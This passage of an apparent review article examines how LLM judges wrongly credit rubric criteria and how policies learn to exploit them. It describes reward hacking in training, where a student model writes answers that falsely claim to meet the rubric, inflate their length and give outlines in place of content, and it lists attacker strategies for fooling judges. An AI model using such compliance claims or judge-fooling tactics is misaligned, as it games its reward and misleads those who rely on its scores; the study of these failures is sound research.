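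This experiment comes closest to demonstrating a cause because only the text of the answer changed. The required content mattered, since removing it eliminated more credits than removing general statements did, but most credits survived without it. The true effect may be smaller, because GPT-5.5 may have left some of the required content in place, and some of the original credits were probably already false, with no such content to delete. The remaining text also discussed the subject in general terms and did not necessarily restate the criterion. The test therefore shows that a judge can accept an answer without the required content, but not how much adding a restatement would help.

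### Types of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted a much larger set of errors, 53,447 false credits from four training runs. In each run, a small model learned to answer medical or science questions, and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B (a model OpenAI released for anyone to run) scored its answers. A credit from this training judge counted as false if all three models on a panel of stronger judges found the criterion unmet.

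To find the types of error, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 each criterion, the training judge's explanation for accepting it and the panel's three explanations for rejecting it. GPT-5.4 then wrote one sentence about the structural reason for the error, without mentioning the subject matter. The researchers clustered these sentences into three types with two subtypes each, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned every case to one of them.

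| Type | Subtype | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion (36.0%) | One required part is missing | 32.9% |
| | Too few items on a required list | about 3% |
| Unstated content treated as stated (34.6%) | The judge infers a claim that the answer never makes | 17.9% |
| | The claim is there, but not the required reason or qualifier | 16.6% |
| Imprecise matching (29.4%) | Only the topic matches | 21.1% |
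| | The answer has a related but different concept | about 8% |

Echoing could exploit most of these. The most obvious is crediting a bare topical match, because an echo is always on the criterion's topic. Another is inferring missing content, since a judge told that a derivation exists may fill it in, as GPT-4 did with some of the clinical diagnoses.

Compound criteria are vulnerable to echoing when one part states a fact and another requires work. For example, a criterion might read "states that auto-ionization is endothermic and explains how this changes the pH". Copying it supplies the fact but not the explanation, and a judge that accepts the first part as enough will credit the whole criterion. A judge could also accept the copied sentence as a claim without its required reason. Echoes benefit least from a judge accepting a related concept in place of the required one, because they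 normally use the criterion's own terms.

None of these percentages measures echoing, because the taxonomy has no separate class for it. If a judge credited an answer for claiming to meet the criterion, the error would probably be classed as inferred content or a topical match, as would credit for an honest but vague answer. GPT-5.4 couldn't have reliably told the two apart, because it was given only the criterion and the judges' explanations, not the answer. Direct evidence comes from the training runs of Wang and colleagues, where a judge sometimes gave high scores to answers that claimed to satisfy the rubric but lacked the requested derivation.

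The mix of error types hardly changed between subjects, over the course of training, or between the two training judges, even though GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore suggest that the errors reflect general limits of checking answers against rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. That is plausible, but the mixes could look more alike than they are because a single model described all the errors and another sorted them into a few broad classes.

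### How often judges give false credit

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible judges on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted a criterion that the panel rejected (a false positive, or false credit) and how often it rejected one that the panel accepted (a false negative), both as shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | False positives, medical | False negatives, medical | False positives, science | False negatives, science |
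|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All seven judges wrongly accepted criteria more often than they wrongly rejected them. The share of criteria wrongly accepted also understates the risk that a judge will credit missing content, because the total includes criteria that the answers did meet. On a related set of medical questions, the untrained model's answers satisfied about 29% of the rubric by weight. If roughly 70% of the criteria in this test were unmet, GPT-5 credited about 6% of the unmet ones and Qwen3-30B-A3B credited more than half.

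The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different company. Its members used the same instructions as the judges being tested. A majority vote decided each verdict for the table, but a case counted among the 53,447 only if all three members rejected it. Each member agreed with the other two on about 95% to 97% of verdicts.

Agreement with human experts was lower. On about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, the panel members' macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails) ranged from 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, level with the panel, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel therefore shows where a judge differs from strong models, but it can't establish that the judge was wrong, especially when that judge is GPT-OSS-120B. It also misses any empty echo that both the training judge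 and at least one panel member accept, because the 53,447 cases exclude it.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three newer judges with human labels. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper ranges. On the RiceChem chemistry answers, they credited 30.1%, 21.1% and 30.4%, respectively, of the criteria that teaching assistants had marked as unmet. On HealthBench, they credited 17.0%, 22.3% and 23.9% of those that human raters had marked as unmet. False credit therefore remained common in inexpensive judges in September 2026. These percentages are higher than GPT-5's 4.4%, but that doesn't show that judges have deteriorated, because the newer figures are calculated over unmet criteria only and use human labels as the reference.

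More expensive models do well even on long texts. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 human verdicts on research reports and on records of AI systems doing programming tasks. They scored 18 judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that a judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best on reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 on programming records, at 89.4%. People scored about the same against the final labels, with 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on programming records.

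Peng and colleagues read the leading models' errors and found two main kinds. In the first, a judge accepted partial evidence as fully satisfying a criterion, even though the researchers had removed criteria that combined several independent conditions. In the second, a judge added requirements that the criterion did not contain, such as particular wording. An answer that echoes the criterion would supply that wording, so an overly literal judge could reject a good paraphrase and still accept the echo.

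Running the same judge again may not expose a false credit. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, yet about 8% of its verdicts in the table were false credits. A majority vote over repeated runs can remove random variation, but not errors the judge makes consistently. Peng and colleagues found that voting over three to five verdicts from one judge improved accuracy, and that further votes added little.

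### Criteria that require something to be present

The content of the criteria matters, as does the quality of the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues divided the 12,956 rubric items described earlier into presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, and absence-based criteria, which require it to avoid errors or other faults. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%, respectively.

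A judge can decide that an answer meets a presence-based criterion by finding one suitable passage, and an author who knows or guesses the criterion can easily write one that looks suitable. For a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", the judge has to check every claim in the answer. An author can still write "This answer contains no errors", but the judge would have to take that claim on trust. This imbalance between the two kinds of criteria is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but not all the ways it might be wrong, bloated or misleading.

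During training on medical questions, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers satisfied, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Mentions of a topic, which also take little knowledge to add, rose from 35.0% to 58.4%, while specific assertions, which require particular facts, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

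These were not false credits, though, because the strong judges accepted them. A disclaimer does satisfy a criterion that asks for one. Much of the 90.2% also belongs to answer-stating criteria, where a copied sentence would contain the required fact. The figure measures how much of a rubric rewards added text, rather than how much of it a submission could satisfy by restating criteria without substance. Linking the figure to judge error is an inference from what the criteria require, because the study tracked how satisfaction changed over training and did not test whether rewriting presence-based criteria reduced false credit.

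### Wording and interference between criteria

A judge's verdict should depend on the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well they could predict verdicts from the criterion alone. They collected verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small judge, and trained a second model to predict them without access to the answers. Its predictions on HealthBench were better than chance, with some accuracy measures above 0.8 out of 1.

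Bagaria and colleagues tested whether this happens only because some criteria are easier to meet than others and their wording shows which. They had another small model write two answers for the same criterion, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they instead kept the answer and reversed the criterion's meaning, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another.

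These results suggest that the judge often failed to connect the answer with the criterion. However, some of the failures may be due to mistakes by the model that wrote the reversed texts. An unchanged verdict could also mean either two rejections or two acceptances, so the figures do not measure how often the judge gave false credit. Bagaria and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause, and a larger judge might do much better.

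The general instructions around a criterion can also have a large effect. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for the permitted verdicts but writes no explanation. Adding a fixed instruction that defined "met" and "unmet" reduced the share of unmet criteria that Jev wrongly credited on RiceChem from 61.1% to 34.9%, with almost no change in how often it rejected criteria that were met. The biggest improvement was on the criterion "Explaining sentence 2: any additional energy becomes kinetic energy", which states a fact without saying what to check. The definitions did not help on HealthBench, where the rate was 30.9% without them and 31.4% with them.

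Verdicts can also shift when a judge marks several criteria in one call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares marking each criterion in a separate call with marking the whole rubric in a single call. With Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, only 36% of answers received exactly the same set of verdicts both ways. Random variation can't explain this, because repeated runs of the same call agreed at least 98% of the time. Just reordering the criteria could change a verdict.

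The 36% figure makes the two methods look further apart than they are. They agreed on individual criteria 88.7% of the time, and at that rate ten independent verdicts would all match in only about 30% of answers. The comparison also doesn't show whether joint marking makes a judge more generous. When Mahmoud and colleagues switched from joint to separate marking on a set of medical answers, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

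The results were different for long answers. Peng and colleagues found that marking several criteria in one call had only small, mixed effects on research reports. On programming records, which averaged about 49,000 tokens, every judge they tested became less accurate when a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. They suggest that the judge's attention is divided among requirements whose evidence is scattered through a long text, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate that this caused the drop.

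### Errors that judges share

A second judge should catch the first one's false credits if the two fail on different answers. Rao and Callison-Burch expected this of decision models and language models, because decision models only return probabilities, while language models reason before they answer. They picked 84 verdicts on which Jev was both wrong and most confident, and compared them with the verdicts of the three newer language-model judges. Of the 252 language-model verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent.

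The result was similar for the Decider, a decision model from another company, with 86.5% repeated against 47.9% expected. Most of this evidence concerns judge error in general rather than false credit. The judges were rating essays, conversations and other texts on scales with several levels, and they mostly gave lower ratings than people had. A judge that wrongly credits an answer for echoing a yes-or-no criterion makes the opposite error, rating the answer too high.

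Peng and colleagues found less overlap, but they counted all errors, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch selected the most confident ones. The errors of Peng and colleagues' three leading judges overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on programming records, which is probably still above chance. If "overlap" means the errors that two judges share as a fraction of all the errors that either makes, independent judges with the same accuracy would overlap by about 4% on reports and 7% on programming records. A second strong judge should therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes, though fewer than if their errors were unrelated.

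Why judges share errors is still unclear. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the judges may all read criteria too literally, lack conventions that the human raters knew, have learned the same habits from similar training data, or be reluctant to give top ratings. Some of the "errors" may also be cases on which people disagree. Their data can't separate these possibilities. Combining the judges' verdicts was not clearly more accurate than using the most accurate single judge in any of their tests.

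## Tests on answers rewritten to match the criteria

Most of the false credits described so far went to answers that were not written to mislead a judge. They show how often judges credit missing content, but not whether an author could get extra credit on purpose. To test this, researchers keep the judge and the criteria fixed, change the answer, and compare the scores.

Most of these experiments make several changes at once, so it's hard to tell which change caused a higher score. For example, an editor might restate the question, add two facts and improve the transitions in the same rewrite.

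### Weak answers edited to suit a rubric

The experiment most like rubric echoing is in *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It started with 1,056 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini edit the worse answer to score higher under a machine-written rubric while keeping its faults. For open-ended questions, GPT-4o-mini could add trivial facts, filler and more academic vocabulary, among other edits. Restating the question as if it were an insight was one of ten kinds of edit, and each answer could have at most eight changes, so some edited answers may not restate the question.

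Six judges then scored every answer separately, with and without the rubric. The table shows how accurately each judge identified the better answer. Scores within half a point of each other count as a tie.

| Judge | Original pairs, no rubric | Original pairs, with rubric | Edited pairs, no rubric | Edited pairs, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2% | 69.8% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
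| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 70.8% | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.6% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 69.3% |
| o4-mini | 73.6% | 74.2% | 71.3% | 71.1% |

The edits lowered the judges' accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average when the judges had the rubric, and by 1.9 points when they didn't. About half of the effect therefore doesn't depend on the judge seeing the rubric, and probably comes from the edited answers looking more polished. The other two points are consistent with judges giving answers some credit just for matching the criteria.

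The effect is modest, and the choice of questions may exaggerate it. Li and colleagues first ran a small trial in each of 12 subject areas, then drew most of their questions from the areas where the edits had worked best. Some of the added facts were correct, so a few edited answers may have deserved a slightly higher score.

The rubric made most judges more accurate on the original pairs but all six less accurate on the edited ones, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length before answering are more vulnerable. Two of the three reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, did lose the most accuracy, but the third, o4-mini, lost almost none.

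Imitating a reference answer worked much better than appealing to a rubric. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini borrowed some of the reference answer's terms and structure, and the judges that had the reference became 9 to 16 points less accurate. But judges without the reference also lost 6 to 11 points. The references came from DeepSeek-V3, generally a stronger model than those that wrote the answers, so borrowing from them may have actually improved the weak answers.

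Mathematics gives a clearer result, because rephrasing a solution doesn't correct a wrong step. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite incorrect solutions to olympiad problems in the style of the official solutions, keeping every error. GPT-4o-mini, which had the official solution for comparison, missed 55% of the errors it had previously located, compared with 8% when the solutions were unchanged. The other four judges also did worse with the rewritten solutions, missing between 27% and 40% of the errors they had previously located. The rewritten solutions imitated an answer key's style rather than a list of criteria, so the test is evidence of broader judge error, but it does show that familiar phrasing can make a judge miss a mistake.

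Li and colleagues also tested edits aimed at gaps in human-written rubrics. In creative writing, they counted an edit as successful if the score rose by at least half a point. Depending on the judge, 15% to 29% of the edited stories met this threshold, 8 to 12 percentage points more than among unedited stories.

They found the problem negligible in role-playing dialogues, where judges deduct points for specific faults instead of giving a general rating. Their figures support this for the three ordinary judges but not for the two reasoning models. With QwQ-32B, scores rose substantially for 30% of the edited dialogues and 15% of the unedited ones. With DeepSeek-R1, the shares were 25% and 13%.

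### The Verified Fool Rate

Instead of editing existing answers, some researchers have a model write new ones with the criterion in front of it. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, use three models for this. An attacker (Kimi-K2-Thinking) receives a question and one criterion, and writes a response that should score highly while violating the criterion's intent. A judge (DeepSeek-V3) scores the response out of 10. If the score is 7 or more, a verifier (Mistral-Large-3) decides whether the response earned it or exploited the criterion. The Verified Fool Rate is the share of all attempts that pass the judge and that the verifier labels as exploits:

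VFR = (1/N) × Σ [score ≥ 7] × [verifier finds an exploit]

N is the number of attempts, which is 500 for each criterion. Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. For example, if 300 of the 500 responses score at least 7 and the verifier labels 200 of those as exploits, the rate is 200/500, or 40%. Low-scoring responses and high-scoring responses that really are good both count as zero.

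Roy and colleagues measured the rate for criteria written by six automatic methods, using questions from four collections of human preferences. The criteria were general ones, such as clarity or factual accuracy, meant for use with many questions. The average rate ranged from 29.7% for a method called Auto-Rubric to 51.7% for one called Inverse CAI. The rate for *PReMISE*'s own method was 46.4% before they tried to repair its criteria.

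A criterion can have a low rate without being good. Auto-Rubric's criteria were so narrow that, in one collection, a typical criterion applied to only 3% of the questions, which gave the attacker little to exploit. The most specific criteria can also be the easiest to imitate. Roy and colleagues give the example of a criterion that requires claims to rest on reported evidence. An attacker can meet it superficially with text that looks like a citation and uses the language of a mechanism but has no real support.

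Agreement between judges did not prevent them from being fooled either. On one collection, Inverse CAI produced only three criteria, one of which favours a response that is "confident and direct in tone". Three judges applied these criteria very consistently, and a single judge usually gave the same verdict when asked again. The Verified Fool Rate was still 68.7%, the highest for any method on any of the collections. Judges can easily agree that a response sounds confident even when it is wrong.

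The attacker used one of six strategies for each response, and none of them is plain restatement. The closest is "Format Over Content", which uses headings and lists to conceal thin or incorrect material. A heading that names a required part of the answer but has nothing useful beneath it is a form of echoing. "Complexity Obfuscation", which uses jargon to hide a lack of substance, overlaps with keyword stuffing if the jargon comes from the criterion. "Hedging and Vagueness" can produce text that stays on the criterion's topic without committing to anything, and "Irrelevant Elaboration" is padding. "False Authority" and "Partial Truth" supply invented or misleading content, which an echo does not do. Roy and colleagues report the rate for each criterion but not for each strategy, so the share due to the echo-like strategies is unknown.

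The rate also depends on the verifier, which was only partly blind. Its instructions left out the attacker's strategy and the exact score, but they included the criterion, the fact that a judge had given the response at least 7, and a list of warning signs, such as invented citations and elaborate formatting, that match several of the strategies.

To check the verifier, three people labelled 42 high-scoring responses. The verifier flagged 22 as exploits, and a majority of the labellers agreed on 16 of those. It missed 3 of the 19 responses that the majority considered exploits. The published rates may therefore be somewhat too high, although the sample is small and included ordinary responses as well as the attacker's.

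### When the criterion itself is wrong

An attacker can also get a high score by following a rubric with the wrong criteria. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks that demand a firm conclusion from evidence that doesn't support one. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer intended to score well on it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored this answer alongside an honest one prepared in advance. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer scored at least as high as the honest one and Claude Opus 5, also acting as verifier, found that the attacker's answer broke the task's rules on what the evidence allows. The share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini.

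One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence contains no such figure. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model nevertheless gave credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that there had been no trials of prevention. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the evidence supports no figure, scored 36. The criterion is answer-stating, but its answer is wrong. The judge applied it correctly, so the fault lies with the rubric, and these results provide little evidence about judges that accept restated criteria.

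Qin and colleagues also tested how much such a rate depends on the verifier. They kept the same 45 rubrics, attacker's answers and judge's scores, and changed only the verifier's set-up. The exploitation rates with three different set-ups were 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. The Verified Fool Rate comes from a single verifier, so it is safer for comparing sets of criteria than as an estimate of how often judges can be fooled.

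### Negated and padded answers

A different approach is to damage a good answer and see whether the score falls. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this in *RubricRobustness*, a 2026 conference paper, with HealthBench and with WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random, or added irrelevant ones, and increased the damage step by step.

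Reversing a sentence's meaning tests whether a judge checks what the sentence claims or only matches words. A negated sentence keeps all the words of the original, as in the earlier example about auto-ionization, so a judge that only looked for the criterion's terms would credit both the true version and the false one.

The judges passed this test, as their scores dropped sharply when Sharma and colleagues negated more of each answer, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. This is good evidence that the judges were doing more than matching words. By contrast, some of the older essay-scoring programs raised the scores of essays with false statements added.

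However, the small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested usually gave the same verdict when they reversed the criterion. They inspected the reversed criteria by hand, so faulty reversals are a less likely explanation. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that results for one judge may not apply to another.

A judge that passes a negation test may still accept an echo. A negated sentence contradicts the criterion, so the judge can detect a false statement, but "This response explains why auto-ionization absorbs heat" contradicts nothing, and the judge has to detect that an explanation is missing. Judges seem to do considerably worse at this, since those in Fan and Yoon's experiment upheld most of the credits they had awarded even when the required content was missing.

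One reason may be that the judge fills in the missing content from its own knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk in grading answers about images. Its judge receives only text, because a judge that can see the image might work out the right answer and credit a response that never states it. For criteria with a definite answer, such as a time or a number, one model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and ordinary code compares the two. In the paper's tests on failing responses, these measures together reduced false credits without making scoring less accurate. The tests cover missing or wrong content in general, not responses that restate the criteria.

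Padding lowered scores much less than negation did. Sharma and colleagues often had to add irrelevant material to more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. The plain-language summary of *RubricRobustness* treats this as a blind spot, because a trustworthy judge should mark down any damaged answer.

The rubric may explain this result as much as the judge does. Most of HealthBench's weight is on criteria that check whether certain content is present, and a padded answer still meets those. If no criterion penalizes irrelevant text, a judge that follows the rubric has no basis for deducting points. The result also shows only that padding does little to lower a score, not that it raises one. Adding a list of compliance claims might therefore do little harm, but it would help only if the judge accepted the claims.

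Short-answer marking provides weaker evidence about wording. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports that swapping words at random for synonyms reduced a judge's accuracy more than other small changes to the input. The judge may have depended on particular terms, which would favour an answer that uses the criterion's own words, or some of the replacements may have changed the meaning, as random synonyms often do. The judge was reliable at marking answers right or wrong, but with five possible labels it called many irrelevant answers partially correct. Nobody had edited those answers to look compliant, so these errors show ordinary leniency.

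### Persuasive language and query words

Adding text to an otherwise unchanged answer gives a clearer result than rewriting the answer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues did this in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), which tested whether persuasive language affects the marking of mathematics solutions. The added language contained no mathematics and should have made no difference, but it raised the scores of wrong solutions by up to 8% on average. This separates the effect of rhetoric from that of content, but not the effect of restating the criteria from that of other rhetoric. Persuasive language includes compliance claims, such as a sentence vouching for the solution's correctness, as well as appeals to the judge's sympathy, which have nothing to do with the criteria.

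The most direct test of added keywords comes from research on search engines. People who evaluate search engines increasingly ask language models to judge which passages are relevant to each query. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with human assessors on 129 queries and 4,222 passages. The scale ran from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing the exact answer).

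The models tended to label too many passages relevant. The human assessors judged about 33% of the passages relevant, while Claude 3 Opus accepted between 50% and 71%, depending on its instructions, and Command-R+ between 70% and 84%. GPT-4o's overall rate was close to the human one, but about a third of the passages it labelled relevant were not. Alaofi and colleagues read the errors and noticed that the wrongly accepted passages often contained the query's words without useful information. The passages GPT-4o wrongly accepted, for example, contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it correctly rejected. All nine models showed a difference in the same direction.

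Passages that share words with a query are also more likely to be about the same topic, so that pattern doesn't prove the words caused the errors. Alaofi and colleagues therefore inserted query words into random passages and into passages the assessors had judged irrelevant. The inserted words strongly influenced the models' labels, even when the rest of the passage had nothing to do with the query. A standard check of agreement with human assessors would have missed this, because several of the models agreed with the assessors about as well as people agree with one another.

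This is direct evidence that repeating the question's vocabulary can win credit from a language model. However, the experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer models have since replaced. The models also gave a single rating for relevance, which partly depends on matching the topic. A judge with a criterion such as "derives the formula" has more specific instructions and might be harder to mislead.

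### Testing restatement by itself

Scalar reward models, which score an answer without written criteria, might also favour answers that repeat the prompt, but there is little evidence. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes a small example in which a reward model scores answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" The bare answer "Rome" scored highest. With "It is Rome", the score dropped at the opening words and rose sharply once the answer appeared. The model gave no bonus for the uninformative opening, but the example covers only one question, and the opening doesn't really restate it.

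Evidence from one training project points the other way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes how developers added penalties as a chatbot, apparently for mental-health support, developed undesirable behaviors. One penalty, created at training step 117, was for replies that restated the user's last message in denser, more clinical language without adding anything. The penalty suggests that such replies had become a problem during training, but it doesn't establish that the reward model scored them higher because of the restatement, since they were also longer and more elaborate.

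A limited literature search found no controlled test of how restating the prompt in an otherwise unchanged answer affects a scalar reward model's score, or of how adding only restated criteria to an unchanged answer affects a language-model judge's score. The ETS patent described earlier comes close to such a test, using words from the question, but its scoring programs are of an older generation.

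The experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could collect answers that fail a criterion, according to people or a panel of strong judges, and make two copies of each. One copy would get a sentence that restates the criterion, and the other would get a neutral sentence of the same length, in case extra text affects the verdict by itself. The effect of echoing would then be:

echo effect = (share credited with the restatement) − (share credited with the neutral sentence)

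The criteria would all need to be answer-describing, because restating an answer-stating criterion supplies the required fact.

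## How training can teach a model to claim compliance

A judge that accepts an empty claim in a student's answer gives that one answer too many marks. If the judge's scores are used as a training reward, accepting the claim also makes the policy more likely to repeat it. Training can therefore make a rare phrase common, even if the policy never sees a rubric.

### How one rewarded claim spreads

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question. Seven of them score 0.5. The eighth is no better, but it contains a compliance claim that the judge accepts, so it scores 1.0. The mean is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is about 0.165, which gives these advantages:

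answer with the claim: (1.0 − 0.5625) / 0.165 ≈ +2.65

each other answer: (0.5 − 0.5625) / 0.165 ≈ −0.38

The advantage is larger than the +1.7 in the earlier groups of four because the claim is rarer. If k of n answers make the claim and the others tie below them, each answer with the claim has an advantage of √((n − k)/k). In a group of eight, that is 2.65 when one answer makes the claim, 1.0 when four do and 0.38 when seven do. When all eight make it, they get the same score and the advantage is zero. The reward then neither encourages nor discourages the claim, because there is no answer without it for comparison.

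The model has to claim compliance by chance before training can reward the claim. If one answer in 1,000 contains such a claim, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers will include one. That is still enough in a large training run. A training step with 512 questions and eight answers to each would produce about four answers containing the claim.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that is visible in the text of an answer, the equation is:

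change in the trait's average = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an answer shows, such as 1 if it contains a compliance claim and 0 if not. ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Their covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose one answer in eight contains a claim, and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.14 and of all others by 0.98. The covariance is 0.0175, so the share of answers with a claim rises from 12.5% to 14.25%.

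Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a simplified policy that chose among 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but some answers had an unrelated trait. The trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones. If no answer had the trait, it could not spread. The equation also closely predicted how a small language model's tendency to follow wrong hints changed as the model trained on arithmetic problems, even though the reward depended only on whether its answers were correct.

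Compliance claims can spread during training in two ways. The judge may give credit for them, or it may ignore them while they happen to appear more often in good answers. An increase in claims therefore doesn't prove that the judge is being misled. To find out, researchers have to check whether the answers deserved their scores.

### Compliance claims on science questions

Wang and colleagues made that check in the most direct study of echoing during training. They compared ways to prepare a model for rubric-based reinforcement learning, using three small "student" models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each student learned from a larger "teacher" model from a similar family. The two Qwen2.5 students, for example, had a Qwen2.5 teacher with 32 billion parameters. The training questions came from HealthBench, ResearchQA (a collection of research questions),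 and the science part of RubricHub, which supplied 28,918 questions. The analysis of compliance claims used the RubricHub questions.

The teacher received each question's rubric, including the weights, while the student received only the question. Wang and colleagues transferred the teacher's knowledge to the student in one of two ways, as a "warm start" before reinforcement learning.

In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher wrote four complete answers to each question, and the student learned to reproduce them. The teacher was told to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, points or scoring.

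In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answer. At each token, the teacher used the rubric to work out how likely each possible next token should be, and the student adjusted its own probabilities to match:

loss = sum over tokens of KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The student got guidance on text it had written itself and never had to copy a complete answer from the teacher.

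Both kinds of student then went through reinforcement learning with the same judge, Qwen3-32B. After 600 steps, Wang and colleagues searched the answers for mentions of the rubric or assurances about an answer's correctness, structure or length. The search flagged 75.2% of answers from the fine-tuned student and 1.7% of those from the distilled one.

The fine-tuned student's training scores averaged 0.830 and the distilled student's 0.894, which gave little sign of a problem. Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, this time requiring evidence for each credit. The judge withdrew credits worth just over half of the fine-tuned student's score, lowering its average to 0.404. The distilled student's average barely changed, at 0.889.

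One question asked for a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution for particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. A Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each state of a physical system at a given temperature. The fine-tuned student wrote that its answer presented the necessary count, gave the partition function (the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1) and derived the distribution. It also claimed that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and ended, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. The length claim was almost certainly false too, because an answer that long would not have fitted within the judge's limit of 8,192 tokens. The distilled student wrote out formulas for the partition function and the distribution, and scored 0.648.

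By step 600, in 41.2% of groups, all eight of the fine-tuned student's answers got full marks. The rubric score no longer distinguished between answers in those groups, as in the worked example. Other parts of the reward, such as penalties for excessive length, still did, but they do not check whether an answer contains a derivation.

One weakness of the comparison between the two students is that only flagged answers went back to the judge, while the rest kept their original scores. Because only 1.7% of the distilled student's answers were flagged, its score could have dropped by at most about 0.017 points, no matter how much false credit its other answers had received. The regrading therefore shows that this student rarely made compliance claims, but not that 0.889 was the right score.

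A separate test reduced this problem by having GPT-4o-mini grade every answer to 500 held-out science questions under instructions that also required evidence. After reinforcement learning, the distilled 7-billion-parameter student scored 0.829 and the fine-tuned one scored 0.815. For the 3-billion-parameter students, the scores were 0.735 and 0.682. The distilled students were still ahead, but by much less. The size of their advantage is uncertain because the tests used different judges and questions, and GPT-4o-mini often gives false credit on science answers.

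### Answer outlines

Wang and colleagues also trained a fine-tuned student whose teacher was told to write a complete answer using the rubric, with no mention of maximizing the score. This student developed another kind of echoing, increasingly writing answer outlines instead of answers.

For example, one question asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, which rearranges files so a mechanical hard drive can read them faster. The student's answer told the reader to discuss the effects on performance and to "provide a final answer" saying that defragmentation is unnecessary. It also asked for a numerical example of how repeated writing wears out a drive, without explaining how drives spread out that wear. The judge gave it 30 out of 30 points, although it revealed only its conclusion and lacked the explanation the question asked for.

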